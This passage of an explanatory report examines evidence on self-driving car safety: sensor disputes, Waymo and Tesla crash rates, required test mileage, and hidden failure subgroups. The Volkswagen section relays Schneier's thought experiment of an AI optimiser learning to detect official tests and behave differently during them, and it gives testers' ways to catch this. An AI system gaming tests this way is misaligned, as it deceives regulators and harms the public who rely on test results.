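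Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In August 2025 he asked which sensor a car should rely on when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, and added that Tesla had switched off its radars "to increase safety", Futurism reported. He is partly right, since a radar that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle can cause needless braking. But a disagreement between sensors is also a useful warning that at least one of them is wrong. A car with only cameras has to judge how well it can see from the images themselves. Waymo, by contrast, regards lidar and radar as important to safety in all conditions, according to Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*.

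Nine crashes do not settle this dispute, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drive in fog and glare. Without that figure, outsiders cannot compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, who also crash in such conditions. The evidence against the warning system is stronger, because a supervising driver relies on a timely alert. At 60 mph, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake travels about 134 metres in that time, so an alert immediately before the crash comes too late to help.

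Much of the evidence is also not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire reply, so no public version exists. In December 2025, Tesla asked for similar protection for marked information about 22 reported incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025).

In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall. The latest published step, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), extended Tesla's deadline for answering eight of the questions to 23 September. The eight included those on the individual crashes, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the changes to reduce false braking.

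### Hand-written limits around a learned planner

A driverless car has no driver to warn, so the car itself has to slow down, pull over or decline the trip. Stopping has its own risks. Cruise's robotaxis reportedly blocked junctions in San Francisco and severely disrupted traffic.

Engineers can make the response predictable by adding a separate program that checks the learned planner's proposed path against written rules, such as a maximum speed or a minimum gap. If the path breaks a rule, the program changes it or substitutes a simple manoeuvre, such as braking in the lane. Engineers can read and test these rules even if they cannot read the planner.

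A sensible rule for fog is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it sees *d* metres ahead, takes *t* seconds to react and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

With 50 metres of visibility, a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the speed limit under this rule is 21.7 metres per second (about 48 mph). On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 36 mph. The rule applies regardless of the planner's confidence and can be set without training examples of fog.

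The rule needs accurate values for *d* and *a*, and the software has to estimate both. If a monitor fails to detect the fog, it will supply a visibility of 200 metres, and the rule will permit a dangerous speed. Similarly, a minimum gap gives no protection from a vehicle that the perception system has missed. Written limits protect mainly against bad planning, unless they use data from a separate sensor.

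Tight limits also make driving worse in ordinary conditions. A car that keeps a very large gap invites other drivers to cut in, and then has to brake to restore it. A rule against crossing a solid line could leave the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Developers respond by adding exceptions, but each exception is another rule that may be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw. Autoware's crashes while it had the right of way show that a reasonable rule can do harm if other people don't follow it.

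Limits can also interact badly with the rest of the software. In the Waymo school bus recall, a feature meant to keep the car out of the way of buses moved it forward after another part of the software had misjudged the scene. The limits therefore need to be tested together with the planner, in the same unfamiliar conditions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A test can also give misleading results because the software behaves differently during it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests. During these laboratory tests, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed speed pattern while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure matched a test. On the road it let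 the cars emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed their official tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The company then admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

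Volkswagen's engineers wrote this rule deliberately. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that an AI system could arrive at the same trick without anyone intending it. A program that searches for the best engine settings would not understand, as a human engineer would, that the trick is cheating. Unless its developers specified that the engine must behave the same way during tests, the program could arrive at the trick as a good solution, and they might see only that the engine performs well and passes.

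Suppose, for example, that the engine scores 90 for performance with its pollution controls on and 100 with them off, and that the program must pass the laboratory test. Always leaving the controls on scores 90, and always leaving them off fails the test. Turning them on only when the steering wheel isn't moving passes the test and scores nearly 100 on the road. If the steering angle is among the inputs, a thorough search will select this rule, even though nobody asked for it.

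Schneier's argument is a thought experiment. It requires an input that distinguishes the test from normal use, and a reward for behaving differently in the two. A driving network trained and tested only in simulation gets no reward for distinguishing simulation from the road. It is more likely to learn a rule that depends on some quirk of the simulator, much as the networks described earlier scored well on recorded drives without seeing current traffic. Developers who also train on road data, with different rewards, could create the conditions Schneier describes.

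Testers can look for either kind of rule by repeating the same manoeuvre in simulation, on a track and on the road, and comparing what the car does. They can also keep the hazard the same and change the details that distinguish a test from ordinary driving, such as the dummy's clothing or the unusually clean road surface.

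## What a crash rate for the whole fleet can show

A fleet rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, across all of a fleet's cars and conditions. It means little without another rate to compare it with, usually that of human drivers. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, for example, comes from 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places (1 − 0.67/3.77 = 0.82). The crash count, the mileage and the human baseline can each distort such a percentage.

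### Crashes, miles and the human baseline

Companies report a far larger share of their automated vehicles' crashes than human drivers do of their own. Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report these crashes, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.

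Waymo deals with this by concentrating on more serious crashes and by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. If the company corrects for unreported crashes by dividing the police figure by 0.68, its uncorrected baseline would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than that baseline, compared with 82% fewer than the corrected one.

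Measures of severity can also be misleading. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 after which the other vehicle was. Companies tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes Jang studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that hurt someone.

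US law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

The baseline must also use the same unit as the fleet's rate. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly like people would seem to crash about three-quarters more often than they do. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, which is unsuitable because it counts crashes instead of vehicles.

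Location matters even more. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It weights its baseline by where its cars drive within each city, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents how people drive rather than how well an alert person can.

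### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, and every mile carried the same independent risk, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*r*.

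Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the required distance is 3.0/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. The standard ISO 21448 has the same formula, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

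The 95% means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a one in 20 chance of driving that many miles without a death. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a fleet with a clean record is safer than human drivers.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A tester who planned on 275 million cannot simply extend the test after a death, because extra chances to pass make an unsafe system more likely to pass. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

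In 2016 these distances looked unreachable, because Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Earlier that year Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would have passed 275 million miles in early July and 360 million by early December.

Even so, Waymo has not shown that its cars are involved in fewer deaths. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. It includes them under "serious injury or worse" because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

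The number of miles needed also depends on which human crash rate is used for comparison. The figure of 1.09 covers all US roads, including rural ones and motorways. IIHS researchers counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in and around Waymo's cities, which is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, and human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A count of one or none would be significantly lower, but a count of two would not quite be. These estimates are rough because Waymo now divides its miles differently among the cities.

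### The evidence on Waymo

Waymo has much firmer evidence on injuries. The table compares its crashes through June 2026, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The first three counts follow from Waymo's published differences. The 95% intervals come from the standard formula for rare events, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
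|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These intervals cover only chance. An error in the baseline could move a result by more, as the correction for unreported crashes did.

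The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Results for a single city can also be less certain than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

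Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles, as described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, it had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

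#### The IIHS study

The strongest evidence from researchers outside the company comes from the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 977 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 reportable or possibly reportable.

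Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
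| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes and means almost nothing. For San Francisco, the two studies give different injury crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Their area includes Oakland and other surroundings, whereas Waymo weights its baseline towards the dense districts its cars serve and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's baseline is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but it involves more adjustments. In San Francisco, the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars is 90% lower than that of human drivers on the company's figures and about 76% lower on those of IIHS.

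Teoh and colleagues had to judge whether crashes were reportable from descriptions that the companies wrote, which were often vague. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable. Their study is also too small to settle how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers in some types of crash. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be chance. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later data covers over five times as many miles and points clearly to fewer injuries among cyclists.

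Jang's study compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, human-driven cars are equally often the one in front and the one behind. Automated cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. This ratio doesn't measure how often automated cars crash, and it could also be low because they brake abruptly and get hit more often.

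Police reports, insurance claims and an outside reading of the crash descriptions all indicate that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities where it has driven most. It is reasonable to treat that result as settled. The exact size of the reduction is less certain. It is still unknown whether the fleet also has fewer deaths per mile, and whether the result holds on motorways, in snow, in newly opened cities or for other companies' cars. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, have prepared separate human baselines for motorways, but Waymo has driven too few motorway miles to use them.

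### When the mix of roads makes the difference

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, because they have no junctions, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. A system that people use mainly on motorways can therefore look safer than human drivers while being worse everywhere. Suppose these are the crashes per million miles:

| | Motorway | City | Share of miles on motorways | All miles |
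|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
| Driving system | 1.2 | 5.0 | 90% | 1.58 |

The system crashes 20% more often than people on motorways and 25% more often in cities, yet its overall rate is 49% lower. To remove the distortion, a researcher asks how often people would crash with the system's mix of roads:

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.30.

The system's 1.58 is 22% worse than 1.30. The same calculation works for weather, time of day or drivers' age if someone knows both the human crash rate and the share of miles in each category.

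Between 2018 and 2022, Tesla issued quarterly reports of the average miles between crashes with and without Autopilot, its driver assistance system designed mainly for motorways. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted these figures for road type using a study that recorded everyday driving in the same models. Adjusting for drivers' age would raise the reported crash rates by a further 11%. Goodall could not compare the result directly with the general public's crash rate, because Tesla's reports did not make clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

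*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) also records that Tesla revised the counts in its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories and correct double counting. Miles between crashes is also an awkward measure, because equal increases in miles don't reduce the crash rate equally. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

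### The Autosteer dispute

On 7 May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA investigated the system and said in its closing report of 19 January 2017 that Tesla's crash rate had fallen "by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The agency had compared the rates of crashes in which an airbag deployed before and after installation, counting all miles driven, whether or not Autosteer was in use. It did not publish the underlying numbers. Elon Musk quoted the finding the same day.

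Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued for it that June. NHTSA refused the request in July, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency's position, the government released the data on 27 November 2018. The company published its reanalysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, on 8 February 2019.

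The mileage data was the problem, because Tesla had not supplied the odometer reading at installation for most cars. For those cars, it had supplied the last reading before installation, the first one after it, or neither.

| Mileage data | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
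| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA divided crashes by miles using the totals in the last row, which gave 86/64.8 = 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 192/235.9 = 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes were in cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before Autosteer. Leaving out those 18 lowers the first rate to 1.05 and the fall to 22%.

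NHTSA had also ignored the roughly 59 million miles that cars in the second row drove between the two readings. Nobody knows how many of those miles came before installation. If half did, both rates are about 0.72 and the improvement disappears.

In the cars with complete data, the crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%. This is the opposite of NHTSA's result, but it is not strong evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, gave the two rates margins of error of 0.13 and 0.15, so the increase is only a little over twice its own margin of error. After estimating some of the missing mileage, Bishop concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference.

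Quality Control Systems Corp. also gave reasons for caution. The complete data covered only 13% of the cars, and the company could not vouch for its accuracy. Cars destroyed in crashes before they received Autosteer would be missing from the data, which makes the crash rate before Autosteer look too low. Other safety features also changed during the period. The Drive objected that NHTSA had not separated the effect of Autosteer from that of automatic emergency braking and collision warning, which IIHS had found to cut frontal collisions by 40%. A better study would have compared the cars with the same models without Autopilot.

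NHTSA's figure had been public for about 16 months when the agency began calling its own analysis "cursory", in May 2018, and for just over two years when someone first published a check of the data. The two NHTSA staff responsible for the original work did not respond when Quality Control Systems Corp. invited them to discuss the problem. After the reanalysis came out, NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the work "with interest" and would comment as appropriate.

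### Adding up miles from different software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The total gives a fair account of what the fleet has done so far, but using it to predict how today's cars will behave assumes that the current version drives like the old ones.

Suppose an old version drove 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and an update then drove 10 million miles with 3.0 per million. The combined rate is

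(120 + 30)/210 = 0.71.

The update made the cars five times as dangerous, but the fleet rate is still 81% below Waymo's human baseline.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's assume that neither the vehicle nor its conditions change. *Certified Control* (2021) is stricter about updates, arguing that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires test evidence from the same version, and considers it probably infeasible to carry evidence over for learned components, because engineers cannot explain how those components work.

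Taken literally, this would mean a company that updates its cars every few weeks could never show much about their safety. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. Waymo relies on a separate process to approve each release. Its results also offer some indirect reassurance. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles and still 82% at 271 million, so the latest 100 million miles cannot have been much worse than the earlier ones.

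At 4 million miles a week, a software version in use for six weeks covers 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo would have 16 at its usual rate, so a fivefold increase in Waymo's rate would be obvious. But human drivers would have only about five serious-injury crashes and probably no fatal ones, so evidence about deaths has to come from many versions together.

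A compromise is to count old miles as partial evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then finds the least favourable conclusion under any set of starting assumptions consistent with those beliefs. In their example, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give 84.4% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would.

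Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, though Zhao and colleagues had already outlined a similar method for them. With either method, someone has to estimate how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Weather records can support such an estimate for summer, but no equivalent record exists for a retrained network. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, the fleet's injury record would have been a good reason for confidence, but that release led to the school bus recall.

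## Finding harm hidden inside a good average

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in every condition. A driving system has 0.5 per million in 99.8% of its miles and 20 per million in the other 0.2%, which all share one rare condition. Its fleet rate is

0.998 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 20 = 0.539

per million miles, about 87% below the human rate. Yet in the rare condition it crashes five times as often as people do.

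This barely shows in the fleet rate. If engineers repaired the fault so that the software matched human drivers in the rare condition, the fleet rate would fall to 0.507, and the software's advantage over people would rise from 86.5% to 87.3%. Over 100 million miles, the repair would prevent about 3 of 54 crashes, but chance alone often changes such a total by 7.

### Why the fault can last for years

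An investigator who suspected the condition could count the crashes in it. In 100 million miles the fleet would drive 200,000 miles in the condition and have about 4 injury crashes there, where human drivers would have 0.8. The standard formula for rare events gives the chance that software as safe as a human would have 4 or more:

*p* = 1 − *e*^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2 + 0.8³/6) = 0.009.

That is good evidence if the investigator chose the condition in advance. But someone who does not know where the fault lies has to test many conditions, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. With 100 conditions and the usual threshold of 0.05, software with no fault could produce about five false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The four crashes are not statistically significant at that threshold.

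At 200 million miles, the expected count is 8 with the fault and 1.6 without it. That gives a *p* of about 0.0003, which is low enough for the fault to pass the significance test. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a month would need more than eight years to drive that far. Even then, detection depends partly on luck, because the actual count may be lower than 8.

| Fleet miles | Expected crashes in the condition | Expected at the human rate | Crashes needed to pass | Chance of having that many |
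|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 | 0.8 | 6 | 21% |
| 200 million | 8 | 1.6 | 8 | 55% |
| 300 million | 12 | 2.4 | 10 | 76% |

A bigger fleet shortens the wait. At Waymo's pace of over 4 million miles a week, driving 200 million miles takes about 50 weeks. But collecting as much data on a condition one-tenth as common would take ten times as long, and the software would change many times in that period.

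The investigator would do better to treat the first four crashes as a reason to look harder. If the investigator tests only this condition on the next 100 million miles, the threshold goes back to 0.05 and three crashes are enough to meet it. The faulty software has a 76% chance of producing at least that many. Testing the condition directly, in simulation or on a track, would be even quicker and would not require anyone to be hurt.

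### When nobody records the condition

All of this assumes that someone has logged the miles and crashes in the rare condition. Suppose the condition is a pedestrian wearing reflective strips at night, and the log records only day or night. If a fifth of the driving is at night, the dangerous miles are 1% of the night miles, and the night rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695.

The software now looks 83% better than human drivers at night. More miles would only make that figure more precise.

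Reflective strips are a real example, although the evidence comes from automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars rather than from driverless software. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), such systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% on average but make a negligible difference on dark roads. The researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track in the dark. With the crosswalk lit to the level that federal guidance recommends, the cars reduced their speed by these amounts on average:

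| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy wearing the strips in any lighting. Road workers wear strips in a similar pattern because marking the moving limbs helps drivers recognise a person. The dummy in the standard IIHS test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so the test could not have revealed the problem. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance.

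Three cars are a small sample, but the motoring organisation AAA found something similar in four others. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the share of night-time test collisions these systems avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Despite this much better average, the effect of high-visibility clothing varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Hidden stratification

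Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. It means that a category in the data contains unlabelled subgroups, and that a model may do much worse on some of them.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The score was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

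Four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients already being treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The average looked good because the network had learned a shortcut that worked for most of the patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that all the newer models it covers also did worse on images without drains.

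#### Labelling, reading and clustering

The most direct way to find such subgroups is to list them in advance and label the test data. When a radiologist did this for hip X-rays, a network that found 98.1% of all fractures turned out to find only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A driving company could also label recorded scenes by weather, lighting and type of road user. But labels are expensive, and the list includes only the subgroups its writers thought of.

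Software can do the labelling cheaply, but its mistakes blur the result. Suppose a detector misses 40% of children and 10% of adults, and only 60% of the people an automatic labeller tags as children really are children. The miss rate in the tagged group is then 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28%, well short of the true 40%. If 1% of the untagged people are also children, their miss rate is 10.3%, and an engineer who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

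(0.99 × 28 − 0.4 × 10.3) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 40%.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to search the dimensions of a car's operating domain. The correction is undefined when the labeller is no better than guessing, because its denominator is then zero.

Reading through the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, can reveal a subgroup that nobody had listed. This works only if someone notices the pattern, and a rare subgroup may account for only two or three of the errors.

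A program can also do the grouping, by clustering images that produce similar activity inside the network and comparing the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 84% of a low-error cluster and 17% of a high-error one, so a person comparing them would have had a strong clue that drains mattered. On X-rays of limbs, the same method separated almost nothing. For object detection, *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that clusters each mistake together with its surroundings. In one false detection, the box contained only three barrels, but the wider view showed them in a motorcycle sidecar, which probably caused the error.

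Clustering can miss the cause of a network's errors, and this weakness is hard to repair. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation that does not matter for its task. If a network has stopped registering some difference between images, its internal activity cannot separate them, even where that difference causes the errors. Recorded attributes do not fill the gap. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter most to patients often do not match the information developers have.

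Crash records are harder to cluster than images. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) used 2,380 US records of crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars. It sorted them into four clusters, then searched each cluster for factors that tend to occur together. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, but so does most driving. The method turns each category into a number, so if clear weather is 1, snow is 2 and cloud is 3, it treats clear weather as closer to snow than to cloud.

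#### False discoveries

Programs that look for groups with many errors will find some even when the software has no systematic fault. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians, and also 5% of the 1,000 who carry umbrellas. A clustering program might pick out 30 umbrella images, 20 of which are misses. An engineer who sees those images could conclude that the detector has trouble with umbrellas, although it misses pedestrians with umbrellas no more often than pedestrians in general. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that do badly on a discovered group often do no worse than average on the complete group it seems to represent.

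Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such programs help people correctly identify where a model fails. They showed 15 people groups of images that an object detector had trouble with and asked them to describe where the detector failed. They then collected new images to match each of the 180 descriptions and measured the detector's accuracy on them. People who saw groups from two leading programs were right more often than people who saw a random selection of errors. However, a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few, and different people often described the same group differently. A group that looks coherent is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone checks it on new data.

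Newer methods build a check into the search. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose possible failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model scored how well each object matched the description, and the program kept a proposal only if errors became more common as the match improved. The method's precision among its ten highest-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

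The program would probably do worse on real data. To build their test, Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the known subgroups with the right answer, which removed the random mistakes that cause most false discoveries. The program also rates a proposal by the steepest stretch of its trend line, and the steepest of many short stretches may be steep only by chance. The team also tried a stricter rule requiring a strong and statistically significant correlation.

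### Comparing types of crash

Jang compared the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have. Jang started with 2,450 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2026. Of these, 828 happened in 2021 to 2024, the years for which the government's national sample of police-reported human crashes is available. Driverless cars were involved in 576 of the 828 if cars with a remote operator count as driverless, and in 456 if they don't. Almost all of the 456 involved Waymo cars.

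A language model assigned each crash to a federal crash type based on the companies' descriptions. The police sample leaves out most minor bumps, so Jang filtered the automated crashes for comparable ones in five ways, using injuries, airbags, towing and a judgment of whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A sixth comparison reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which the automated cars drive. Two differences held in all six comparisons under both definitions of driverless. Each figure below is a crash type's share of driverless crashes divided by its share of human crashes.

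| Crash type | Including remote operators | Excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turning across another's path | 0.23–0.46 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19–0.56 | 0.16–0.42 |

Shares are easy to misread because a type of crash can make up a larger share of the total while happening less often. Suppose human drivers have 10 reversing crashes and 90 others over some distance, and a driverless fleet has 5 and 9 over the same distance. Reversing rises from 10% of crashes to 36%, even though the fleet has half as many reversing crashes. Converting shares to rates requires the overall crash rate, which IIHS researchers put at 0.32 of the human rate for Waymo. Multiplying that by 0.09 to 0.32, from the column that is nearly all Waymo, gives 0.03 to 0.10, or 90–97% fewer crashes of the turning type per mile. This estimate is rough because the two studies use different human drivers,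 but it fits Waymo's own figures for intersections.

Reversing crashes at first seemed 10.3 times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones, and sideswipes 2.2 times as common. Both excesses came from counting companies' tows of their own cars, which are a poor guide to severity. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34.

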